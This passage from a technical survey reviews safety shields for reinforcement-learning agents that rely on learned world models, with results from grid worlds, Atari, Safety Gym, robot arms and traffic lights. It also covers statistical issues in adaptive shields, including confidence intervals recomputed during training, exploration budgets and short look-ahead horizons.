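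As with learned automata, the shield can keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct the model, for instance if the untrained safety predictor labels every state as unsafe. The paper therefore introduces the shield gradually. In the grid world, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until episode 20, on in every second episode until episode 30, and always on after that. Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained with this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents shielded from the start.

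The table compares the latent shield with no shield and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Test figures are violations per episode, and training figures are total violations, averaged over five agents.

| Task | Test, latent shield | Test, no shield | Test, CPO | Training, latent shield | Training, no shield | Training, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 0.30 | 2.25 | 13.43 | 1,262 | 2,306 | 16,455 |
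| New grid each episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 19.60 | 14,018 | 15,309 | 18,705 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 3.40 | 58 | 90 | 973 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 92 | 158 | 3,126 |

In both grid worlds, the shielded agents had about one-seventh as many violations at test time as the unshielded ones. The effect during training was much smaller when the grid changed every episode. The difference was about 1,300 violations, well below the standard deviation of nearly 4,700 between unshielded agents. CPO trained for two to five times as long as the others, which inflates its training totals.

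A fourth agent used a shield that looked ahead in the real simulator instead of a learned model. This agent had no violations in either grid world, during training or testing. The violations under the latent shield therefore come from differences between the two shields, such as model errors, the small number of simulated futures and the delayed start.

The paper states that safety under the true dynamics "is not guaranteed" and depends on how accurately the model captures them. It also acknowledges that the agent must visit unsafe states during training to learn what they are. The agent protected by the simulator never visited such states, which the paper suggests is one reason its world model made poorer predictions.

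### Extending the look-ahead with a critic

Six steps are too few for dangers that build up slowly, but running the model for longer lets its errors accumulate. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore adds a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the future cost of continuing with the agent's policy from a given latent state, where each violation has a fixed cost C. The shield simulates 15 steps and uses the critic to estimate the cost after that, so it can look 30 steps ahead, or about two seconds of Atari play.

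They also replace the safe-or-unsafe label with a predicted cost and train a backup policy to minimise it. When the shield rejects an action, the backup policy takes over, which is more sensible than taking a random action. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) presents a second version, adds a theory for learned models, and names the method approximate model-based shielding (AMBS).

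AMBS counts a simulated future as safe if its total discounted cost is below

γ^(T − 1) · C

where γ is the discount factor and T is the look-ahead of 30 steps. A certain violation within T steps always costs at least this much, so the shield detects it if the predictions are right.

However, the critic returns an average. With a γ of 0.997, the threshold is about 92% of C. If the last simulated state leads to a violation half the time, the critic's estimate is about half of C, and the future counts as safe. If all the simulated futures end in such states, the shield accepts an action with about a 50% risk of a violation. By these formulas, the critic extends the look-ahead only for violations that are almost certain. To avoid excessive caution, Goodall and Belardinelli also train two critics and use the lower estimate, which makes the shield more likely to miss a danger. Instead of classifying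 each future as safe or unsafe, a designer could add up the estimated probabilities of a violation beyond the horizon.

### How many futures the shield needs

The shield estimates the probability of staying safe from m simulated futures. If the model were exact and the program could recognise every violation, Hoeffding's formula would give the number of futures needed to be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ. With a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli reserve half of ε for sampling error and the other half for model error, which quadruples that number:

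m ≥ 2 · ln(2/δ) / ε²

The permitted risk Δ is 10% in the experiments, and ε is 9 percentage points. The shield accepts an action if the share of safe futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε, or 99%. It simulates 512 futures, so at most five may contain a violation. If the estimated share is within ε of the true probability of staying safe, every accepted action has a true risk of at most 10% over the look-ahead.

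For 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 328 futures with an exact model and 1,309 with a learned one. The 512 futures are enough for an exact model but give only about 75% confidence for a learned one. This shortfall matters little in practice, because the inequality is loose for small probabilities. If five of 512 futures contain a violation, a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts the risk in the model at no more than about 2.5% with 99% confidence, which leaves about 7.5 percentage points of the permitted 10% for model error.

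This formula requires many more futures when the limit is stricter. If Δ were 1% and ε were 0.9 points, it would require about 131,000 before every action.

### Errors that more futures cannot remove

Suppose a fast move has an 8% chance of causing a slip, but the world model puts the chance at 3%, and the shield blocks any move whose estimated chance is above 5%. If the shield simulates 100 futures of a single fast move, about three contain a slip on average. About 8% of the time, six or more do by chance, and the shield blocks the move. With 10,000 futures, the estimate is almost always close to 3%, so the shield almost always permits the move. Simulating more futures reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the model's error, so the shield makes the wrong decision more consistently.

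The theorem for learned models therefore needs a second condition. In every state, the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state must be at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps. For 30 steps and an ε of 0.09, the limit is 0.003.

Even this condition is too weak for the proof. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the risk is then off by at most ε/2, or 4.5 percentage points. But the step-error bound from the previous section allows an error of up to n times the distance, which equals ε, or 9 points. An error close to that is possible. If the robot slips once in about 333 steps, the true risk over 30 steps is 8.6%, while a model that never predicts a slip gives a risk of zero.

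The version for continuous environments corrects this. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, require the KL divergence in every state to be at most

ε² / (2n²)

Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by ε/(2n), or 0.0015 with the settings above. The KL divergence may be at most 0.0000045.

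For an environment with finitely many states, the 2023 theory gives the number of tries needed for observed frequencies to be this accurate. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, a distance of 0.0015 with 99% confidence would take about 57 million tries of each relevant action in each state. There is no comparable formula for camera images. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the latent state retains everything that past observations reveal about the true state, the resulting error in predicting the next true state is no larger than the error in predicting the next latent state. Training the world model reduces the latent-state error and so limits the true-state error. But their experiments recorded only rewards and violations, not either error.

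The paper calls the condition quite strong and suggests that it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety, although the designer would still have to check the model there.

The theorem also covers only the actions the shield accepts. When the shield rejects an action, safety depends on the backup policy, which is another neural network trained in the same world model. Like other shields that limit the risk of each decision, AMBS does not limit the risk of a whole run.

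### Results in games and driving tasks

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games with DreamerV3, a newer Dreamer agent. They compared it with unshielded DreamerV3 and with a method that subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Each agent trained once, for 10 million steps.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, AMBS | Best score, no shield | Best score, AMBS |
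|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

AMBS had the fewest violations of the three in every game. Compared with no shield, it reduced violations by 21% in Enduro, a racing game, and by up to 97% in Kung-Fu Master. Two standard agents without a world model had even fewer violations in Enduro (108,000 and 129,012). Each game had only one training run, so smaller differences such as the one in Enduro may be due to chance.

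The scores are higher because avoiding violations also helps the agent score in several of these games, where a violation means being hit or losing a life.

Safety and reward conflict more in Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks in which the shortest route to a goal often crosses a hazard. The agent's policy kept steering toward the shortest route, the shield kept braking, and rewards varied widely between runs. Goodall and Belardinelli solved this by also subtracting a penalty for predicted violations from the policy's training signal. The table shows results for the simplest version of this penalty, averaged over five runs.

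| Task | Violations, AMBS | Violations, penalty only | Reward, AMBS | Reward, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vehicle, few hazards | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Simple vehicle, more hazards | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car, few hazards | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

AMBS reduced violations by 43% to 63% but learned more slowly. In the easiest task, the agent still had about nine violations per 1,000 frames, averaged over training. When training ran ten times as long, the simplest penalty became unstable. Two versions that also reduce the weight of rewards earned through unsafe behaviour stayed stable.

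These results are good evidence that looking ahead in a learned model can prevent many accidents. They do not test the theorem, because the counts cover all of training, including the period when the model was still poor. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees at that stage, since every component has to learn from scratch.

### Learning a safety value in advance

Simulating hundreds of futures before every action takes time, and robots may have to react many times per second. Robotics researchers have developed latent safety filters, faster shields that do most of the computation during training. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one for failures that are easy to see but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

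They first train a world model on recorded robot data and then a classifier that assigns each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. A second network learns a safety value V from the equation

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max E[V(z′)] }

The maximum is over all actions, and E is the average over the next latent states z′ that the model predicts. If the model has no randomness, V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means a failure is unavoidable, even if none is visible yet. In one simulated run, the value became negative at step 14, when blocks began to tip, and the blocks had fallen by step 28.

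The program learns V entirely inside the world model, so this stage causes no real accidents. It starts each simulated run from a recorded observation and stops after a limited number of steps (25 in the first test), before the model drifts too far from the data. During operation, the shield predicts only the next latent state. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise a safety policy, trained together with V, takes over.

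When the model is random, the average in the equation can make a dangerous state look safe. Suppose that even the best action in some state has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 10% chance of leading to a value of −1, where failure is unavoidable. The state can then have a value of 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.4 used in the simulated block task, so the shield would let the robot enter. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead.

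The first test was a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a problem whose exact answer could be computed. The test used 250 starting states from which an exact controller could keep the car safe. The policy learned from images kept it safe from 240 of them, and a policy trained in the same way on the car's true position and dynamics kept it safe from 246.

A harder task was to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The shield reduced the share of runs with a violation from 36% to 20%, and every run ended in either success or a violation. The difference is only eight runs, with 50 runs per method, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

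Nakamura and colleagues also tested their shield on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of sweets. The training data contained 1,300 recordings, 150 of them deliberate pick-ups that spilled sweets. For a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations, the shield reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4, a drop of 63.6%. The remaining spills were mostly small. A careful policy performed about equally well with and without the shield.

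They write that even a perfectly computed safety value would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In their example, the world model was trained on recordings in which the car never turned right, so the shield classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This error only restricts the car unnecessarily, but missing data can also cause the shield to miss a danger. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in the world model can carry over into the safety value.

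Later work has made such shields more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025), for example, lets a user specify what counts as a failure by supplying an image during operation.

### Where the safety labels enter training

A latent shield can block too much as well as too little. If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation nearly the same latent state, a shield that reliably blocks the unsafe one must block the safe one too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how often this happens.

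They divide the latent states and actions of a log into cells of similar cases and label each logged transition as safe or hazardous. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. For example, if a log contains 1,000 safe transitions and 450 of them share a cell with a hazardous transition, the overlap is 45%. A shield that makes one decision per cell and refuses every logged hazardous transition must refuse every cell that contains one, so it also refuses at least those 450 safe transitions.

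The test was a maze in which a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block is placed at random and appears only in the camera images, while the ball's position and speed are also available as numbers. When the shield rejects an action, the ball brakes. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using the safety labels: to train a classifier on the latent states of a finished world model, to help train the world model, or to train a separate encoder used only by the shield.

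All three shields set their thresholds by conformal calibration. The classifier gives every action a danger score, and the shield refuses actions whose score reaches the threshold. To set the threshold, the program sorts the scores of n hazardous actions not used in training from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position δ(n + 1), rounded down. If new hazardous actions come from the same distribution, the shield accepts one with probability at most δ. With 598 hazardous actions for calibration and a δ of 2%, the threshold is the eleventh-lowest score.

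| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two designs, while accepting hazards at practically the same rate. The planner reached as many goals with this encoder as it did without a shield. Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little.

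To find the reason, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The shield with the separate encoder made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs. The shield with the jointly trained world model did so for 10%, and the shield with the finished world model did so for none, because its encoder had discarded information about the block. The 2% bound still held for these shields because it applies to an average over all hazards, most of which involved the walls.

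Latent shielding and AMBS also train their safety predictors jointly with the world model, but the result may not carry over to them. The world model in the maze learned only to predict its own next latent state and to infer actions, so it could ignore the block. Their Dreamer models also have to reconstruct the image, so their training favors latent states that retain visible objects.

The refusal rates also depend on how easily a classifier can use its input. Even with the exact positions of the ball and the block, the same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. The overlap depends on the size of the latent cells. With twice as many cells, the overlap fell to 37% for the separate encoder and to between 78% and 86% for the other two, so a designer should compare encoders only at the same resolution.

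The study covers one maze and one type of world model, and its 2% bound applies to random actions like those in the log. A planner proposes different actions, so the bound may not hold. In tests with the planner, 6% of episodes using the shield with the separate encoder ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two shields and 37% without a shield.

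## Updating the model and the shield while the agent is learning

A designer who has no logged data or simulator must let the agent collect the data, so the agent needs a shield before there is data to compute one. If this first shield blocks actions that might be unsafe, the agent can't observe the outcomes that would improve the model, but a more permissive shield lets accidents happen until the model is accurate enough for the shield to prevent them.

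Too much caution tends to last longer than too little because, as with wrong merges in learned automata, accidents expose actions that the shield wrongly permits, but no new data arrive for actions that it wrongly blocks. Bad luck alone can make the shield block a safe action. Suppose the robot makes 30 fast moves on each of many tiles, and the shield blocks fast moves on any tile where more than 5% of them end in a slip. On tiles where the true slip probability is 3%, two or more slips occur 23% of the time, and the shield blocks the move. At each later update, another unlucky series of slips can lead the shield to block fast moves permanently on a tile where they are safe.

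### Traffic lights that adapt to the traffic

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes an early shield whose model is updated during operation. The shield overrides a traffic light's controller to reduce waiting times, so it protects performance rather than safety. It weighs the difference in queue length between the two directions against a fixed penalty for each intervention.

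Each model state consists of the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's current command. Because queues can grow without limit, the program counts cars only up to a cut-off, which starts at three per road and is raised when longer queues appear. After each observed transition, the program multiplies the stored counts for that state and action by a discount factor λ, then adds 1 to the count for the next state that occurred. It estimates the probability of each next state by dividing its count by the total for that state and action. Every 500 simulated seconds, the program computes a new shield from these estimates.

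In the first experiment, one road's share of the traffic at a junction suddenly rose to 65%. The controller kept changing the lights every 20 seconds, and long queues built up. Adding the adaptive shield cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. When interventions carried a high penalty, the shield began to help only after the program had raised the cut-off several times. A simulation of central Helsinki with a blocked highway and six shielded junctions gave similar results. Recomputing the shield took 0.2 seconds with a cut-off of ten cars per road and 15 seconds with a cut-off of 30.

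The discount lets the model follow changes in traffic, but it also discards evidence. In the long run, the weights of all past observations add up to 1/(1 − λ). Pranger and colleagues used a λ of 0.3, which gives a total of about 1.4, so the latest observation determines 70% of the estimate. They found that other values changed the waiting times only slightly. The same setting would be useless for the robot beside the pit, because the estimated slip probability would jump to 70% after a slip and fall below 1% after four successful moves. Distinguishing a slip probability of 3% from one of 8% requires keeping evidence from hundreds of moves, for example with a λ of 0.999.

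### An adaptive shield for safety

The adaptive probabilistic shield by Brorholt and colleagues applies a similar loop to safety. The designer supplies the transition graph, and the agent collects the data for the probabilities. The program first computes an interval MDP and a shield from an empty database. The agent then trains under this shield while the program records every transition. After 1,000 episodes, the program computes new intervals and a new shield from all the data so far, and the loop continues. Tappler and colleagues also alternate between learning a model and computing a shield, but they learn the states as well as the probabilities.

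By default, the intervals are the linearly updating intervals of Suilen and colleagues. The shield looks 100 steps ahead and permits actions with a worst-case risk of at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones, as the shield of Galesloot and colleagues does.

The fallback makes the first shield less strict than it sounds. Suppose the robot starts with no data on either kind of move, so every slip probability could be anywhere from 0.01% to 99.99%. In the worst case, moving fast and moving slowly both almost certainly lead to a fall. Neither meets the 5% limit, but their risks are almost equal, so the fallback permits both. The robot is practically unshielded until the first update. In the experiments, the cautious shields also relied mainly on the fallback during the first 1,000 episodes.

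Brorholt and colleagues also tested optimistic shields, which use the lowest rather than the highest risk that the intervals allow. An optimistic shield permits almost everything at first and blocks an action only when the data show it is dangerous. For example, after 100 fast moves with 3 slips, the linearly updating interval runs from 2.7% to 11.8%, so the optimistic shield permits the move and the cautious one blocks it. After 100 moves with 8 slips, the interval runs from 7.3% to 16.4%, and both shields block the move. If the robot slips 3% of the time, the cautious shield needs about 500 fast moves, with about 15 falls, before it permits the move.

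A cautious shield blocks actions known to be high-risk and actions with too little data to judge their risk. To keep collecting data on the latter, the agent ignores the shield in 5% of its steps and picks at random from all actions.

### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues ran 21 configurations of their method, with 100 repetitions each, in environments of 202 to 2,000 states:

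- **Aircraft:** a plane must keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- **Antlion:** an ant must get past a predator, and the closer it is, the more likely it is to slip towards it.
- **Sinkholes:** an agent heads for goals of different value and must avoid holes.
- **Crossroads:** the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps.
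- **Gravity:** the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, and later checkpoints are riskier.

In most of these environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The unshielded agent generally had more, although it lost reward for every violation. The difference was largest in the crossroads and gravity environments. In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent's final policy led to a violation in 99.2% of episodes, compared with 3.9% under the adaptive shield and 4.5% under the shield with the true probabilities. Shielding also lowered the average reward there, from 30.4 without a shield to 19.9 with the true probabilities and 8.3 with the adaptive shield.

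The first update usually changed the shield the most. In three environments the agent's reward dropped at that point because the agent had learned to work with the old shield, then recovered as the policy adapted. The first update also brought most of the improvement in the model, measured by the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities. Later data mostly refined the estimates for transitions that the agent already used often.

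The table shows how the time between updates affected the final policies. Each cell gives the share of unsafe episodes, followed by the average reward. In the crossroads environment, the agent always chose the safe road, so the time between updates made no difference.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9%; 14.9 | 9.7%; −10.7 | 5.4%; 78.7 | 0.0%; −2.3 |
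| 500 | 10.5%; 15.0 | 11.0%; −10.5 | 4.1%; 84.8 | 1.9%; 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.3%; 14.9 | 4.5%; 5.3 | 3.6%; 57.1 | 3.9%; 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 7.8%; 14.8 | 3.7%; 6.2 | 3.6%; 54.4 | 3.5%; 11.0 |
| 2,000 | 7.0%; 14.7 | 4.0%; 6.1 | 3.6%; 57.9 | 8.2%; 12.9 |

More frequent updates made the aircraft and antlion policies less safe, even though the shield used fresher data. A likely reason is that they also shorten the nearly unshielded first phase. With an update after 250 episodes, the first real shield is built from a quarter of the default amount of data, and the agent then mostly collects data on the routes this shield steers it toward. The gravity results showed the opposite trend, as longer intervals brought more reward and an interval of 2,000 episodes doubled the default risk. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single schedule is best.

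### Why caution did not make the aircraft safer

In the aircraft environment, the cautious estimates did not produce the safest policies. With the default settings, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for one of the less cautious estimators.

Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the agent explores. It first finds an imperfect route and uses it often, so the intervals along that route become narrow. Unexplored alternatives keep wide intervals, so their worst-case estimates are worse even if they are actually safer. Because the other plane moves at random, the model needs more data here than in the other environments, and the shield relies for longer on its fallback, which keeps the agent on the familiar route.

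Suppose the robot has made 1,000 moves on one path with 80 slips, and 20 moves on another with no slips. The linearly updating intervals have upper limits of 8.9% and 20%, so a cautious fallback chooses the first path. If the true slip probabilities are 8% and 2%, this is the wrong choice, and the robot never collects the data that would reverse it. An optimistic shield compares the lower limits, which are 7.9% and almost zero, and permits only the second path. Either that path turns out to be safer, or new slips raise its lower limit.

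Optimistic shields are permissive early on, which suits systems where a few violations during training are tolerable, but the comparison doesn't make them the better choice in general. A cautious shield needs an additional mechanism, such as the random exploration described above, to avoid locking in its first solution. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This kept it from finding better routes in the antlion and gravity environments, but in some of the others the first route was good enough that the restriction had no significant effect on reward.

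### Learning about risky actions from safe ones

The agent needs to explore outside the shield only if nothing else provides information about the blocked actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses models in which the same unknown quantities determine the outcomes of both safe and risky actions, so safe actions can provide that information.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, with unknown θ and φ. The shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If B is the strongest braking command, the train brakes at a rate of at least

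b = (lower bound on θ) · B − (upper bound on φ)

and from speed v it stops within v²/(2b). At 40 metres per second, a guaranteed rate of 0.5 metres per second squared gives a stopping distance of 1,600 metres. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, the distance shrinks to 1,000 metres, and the shield lets the train keep its speed for another 600 metres.

These measurements come from ordinary driving. Gentle commands also provide information about θ and φ, so the train doesn't have to approach the stopping point dangerously fast to show how well it brakes. An expert proves once, before deployment, that the shield is safe for any correct bounds and that tighter bounds can never make a safe state unsafe. The framework checks that the bounds are statistically sound inferences from noisy measurements. The agent can learn to manage its safety budget by choosing which inferences to make.

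The method requires a correct formula and initial bounds that guarantee some braking. If the real brakes fade under heavy use, data from gentle braking will make the train look safer than it is. Pooling the slip counts of similar tiles has the same advantage and weakness.

### Intervals that fail when a program recomputes them

Heck and colleagues note that combining their shields with methods that learn a model during training could give provable safety, provided the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. Intervals computed from a fixed log provide such a guarantee, but recomputing them during training can invalidate it.

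A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true probability at one sample size chosen in advance. Recomputing the interval as data arrive raises the chance of at least one miss, though by less than if each update used entirely new data. For an interval with an error rate of exactly 5%, that chance is about 19% over ten equally spaced updates and 37% over 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of updates grows without limit. This happens because, although the observed frequency gets closer to the true probability, its error measured in standard errors keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

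The shield makes this worse by influencing when data collection stops. After an unlucky series of slips, it blocks the action, so the estimate stays at its most pessimistic point. The number of tries then depends on their outcomes, but the standard formulas assume it is fixed in advance.

Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work on estimating MDPs from repeated rounds of sampling. Those methods use the entire permitted error probability again in every round, which invalidates their proofs. Suilen and colleagues do not allow for repeated updates when they compute Hoeffding intervals, and neither do Brorholt and colleagues in the variant of their shield that uses such intervals. Both groups prefer linearly updating intervals, which have no guarantee for a finite log, so repeated updates cannot invalidate one.

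One remedy is to divide the permitted error over the updates as well. The i-th interval for a transition could get an error of δ_T / (i(i + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than δ_T, however many updates follow. For the earlier log of 10 slips in 1,000 fast moves, with a δ_T of 0.0005, a single Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of 2.6%. If this is the twentieth update, the upper limit rises to 3.5%. Only one of the earlier methods that Kueffner and colleagues review divides the error, and it reduces the share by a constant factor each time. Halving the share at every update would give an upper limit of 4.5% in this example. If the share falls by a constant factor and the updates are evenly spaced, the intervals never shrink to zero width, because the smaller shares offset the narrowing from more data.

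The proof for this remedy requires the designer to fix the sample sizes in advance, for example at 100, 200, 400 and 800 tries of each action. Updating every 1,000 episodes doesn't meet this condition, because the number of fast moves in those episodes depends on earlier slips and how the shield responded to them. The designer can still recompute the shield at any time, but should use the interval computed for each action at the last planned sample size it reached.

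A confidence sequence, the other remedy, is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the chosen confidence, whatever the sample size. One construction tests every possible slip probability q with an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each outcome at odds that are fair if q is the true value. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ_T is at most δ_T. The designer therefore rules out q once the money exceeds 1/δ_T. For a gambler who starts by considering all slip probabilities equally likely, the rule is to keep every q for which

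(N + 1) · P(k slips in N tries, given q) ≥ δ_T

For 10 slips in 1,000 tries, the interval runs from 0.12% to 3.5%. It is about as wide as the twentieth interval under the first remedy, but the designer may compute it after every move and stop whenever the result looks good.

Kueffner and colleagues report that their tool, which combines confidence sequences with better-directed sampling, needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. Their agent explores unsafe states freely, so this result measures how many samples learning takes, not how safe the agent is while it learns. But the statistical guarantee on the confidence intervals doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the intervals are suitable for an adaptive shield.

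The designer can also intersect each new interval with all earlier ones. The intervals then never widen, so the worst-case risks never rise and any action that has met the 5% limit continues to meet it. This removes the sudden reversals that disrupt training, but prevents the shield from adapting if the slip probability changes.

### Setting up an adaptive shield

The designer must first decide what protects the agent before there are enough data. A log from a careful operator or a rough simulator can supply the first estimates. Otherwise they come from the prior, and a heavy prior takes many observations to outweigh. For example, with a prior equivalent to ten slips and ten successes, the estimated chance of a slip is still about 8% after 100 fast moves without one, so a shield with a 5% limit would keep blocking the move. If the designer knows one safe action, such as stopping, the fallback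 should use only that action until real data arrive, because a fallback that compares equally uncertain actions permits nearly all of them.

The risk threshold of a probabilistic shield can also change during operation and differ between states, as Jansen and colleagues point out. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it gradually. This makes sense in a simulator or a padded test area, but on a system that can do serious harm from the first day, the shield would be most permissive when the model is least accurate.

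Suilen and colleagues update their model whenever the number of times an action has been tried, or a transition observed, doubles. This produces many updates while data are scarce and few later on. After a million tries, an action's count has doubled only about 20 times, so the permitted error doesn't have to cover many intervals. Doubling also avoids frequent small changes to the shield, which the agent would have to adapt to.

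The designer must also decide how much exploration to allow outside the shield. If the robot picks at random between fast and slow in 5% of its steps, it makes an unshielded fast move on 2.5% of tiles, or about one such move every four crossings. If the slip probability p is 8%, this adds a risk of about 2% per crossing. It would then take about 1,440 fast moves to establish with a confidence sequence that p is above the 5% limit, which means 5,800 crossings and 115 falls. If p is 1%, showing that it is below the limit takes about 500 fast moves and five falls.

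The designer doesn't need to prove that a dangerous action is dangerous, because the shield blocks it either way. A cap on accidents therefore avoids most of the harm from testing such actions. If the robot stops exploring a fast move after its tenth fall, a move that causes a fall 8% of the time reaches the cap after about 125 tries. A move with a 1% fall rate has only about a 3% chance of reaching the cap within its first 500 tries, and the robot loses reward if that move is wrongly blocked.

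Random exploration also takes much of its risk on actions that the shield already permits or that are already known from the data to be dangerous. If even the best-case risk in the interval is above the limit, further tries are pointless, and if the worst-case risk is below it, the agent can use the action normally. Only actions in between need unshielded tries, and the agent should make them in states from which it can continue safely if nothing goes wrong. The robot could try one fast move on a level tile and cross the rest slowly, but on the ninth tile of the sloping row, one fast move would force a second.

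## Reported safety violations by shields with a wrong model

Some accidents under learned shields come from bad estimates. Earlier examples include shields built from point estimates, automata that merge states with different dangers, and the adaptive aircraft shield that kept its agent on a familiar but riskier route. In other experiments, the main problem was instead that the shield looked too few steps ahead, the sensors missed a quantity that mattered, perception supplied the wrong state, or the system moved differently from the one in the model. All these failures happened in experiments rather than in products in service. Most of the experiments were simulated, but two groups also used physical robot arms.

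### Dangers beyond the horizon

Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon of their adaptive shield from 6 to 200 steps and kept its risk threshold at 5%. The table shows the final policies in the two simulated environments where the horizon mattered most.

| Horizon | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Gravity, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40.1% | 99.2% | 30.4 |
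| 6 steps | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 steps | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In the crossroads environment, the shield can prevent an accident only when the agent chooses between the two 100-step roads. With a 75-step horizon, it leaves out the risk of the last 25 steps. If the 40.1% were spread evenly over the road, even a 12-step horizon would give a risk of about 6%, and the shield would block the dangerous road. Since the 75-step shield permitted that road, most of the danger must lie near the end.

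Once the agent has covered a quarter of the road, the horizon reaches its end and the computed risk rises above 5%. By then the agent cannot turn back, so the shield's fallback permits the only move left. A shield with exact probabilities and the same horizon would have failed in the same way.

A shield with a short horizon can also underestimate a small, constant risk that accumulates over many steps. Suppose the robot enters a one-way track of 1,000 tiles and has a 0.05% chance of falling on each. A 75-step shield computes a risk of 3.7% and lets the robot enter, although the risk over the whole track is 39%. A 200-step shield computes 9.5% and blocks the entrance.

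In the gravity environment, the violation rate fell gradually as the horizon grew. The well probably pulls the agent in over many steps, so each increase in the horizon covers more of the possible crashes. The reward also fell. At 100 steps, about half of the lost reward came from uncertainty about the model, since a shield with the true probabilities earned 19.9.

A longer horizon made little difference in the other three environments. Aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, and their violation rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.3%. A designer can therefore start with a horizon at least as long as the longest stretch over which the agent cannot reverse a choice.

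If the designer can prove that some region is safe forever, a shorter horizon is enough. In Bastani's cart-pole test, the shield looked only 100 steps ahead but kept the pole up for 1,000 steps, because each planned recovery had to end in such a region. Bastani describes the longer run as a change in the environment, but the dynamics were the same as in the model, so the test does not show how the shield performs with a wrong model.

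Looking further ahead does not help against an agent that keeps choosing small new risks. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a bound for shields with an absolute threshold λ. If the agent starts safely and the shield always leaves it an action, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

This bound does not depend on the shield's horizon, because a permitted action can lead directly to an accident with probability up to λ, however far ahead the shield looks. With λ = 5%, the bound on the probability of an accident within 100 steps is 99.4%.

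### Quantities that the sensors do not measure

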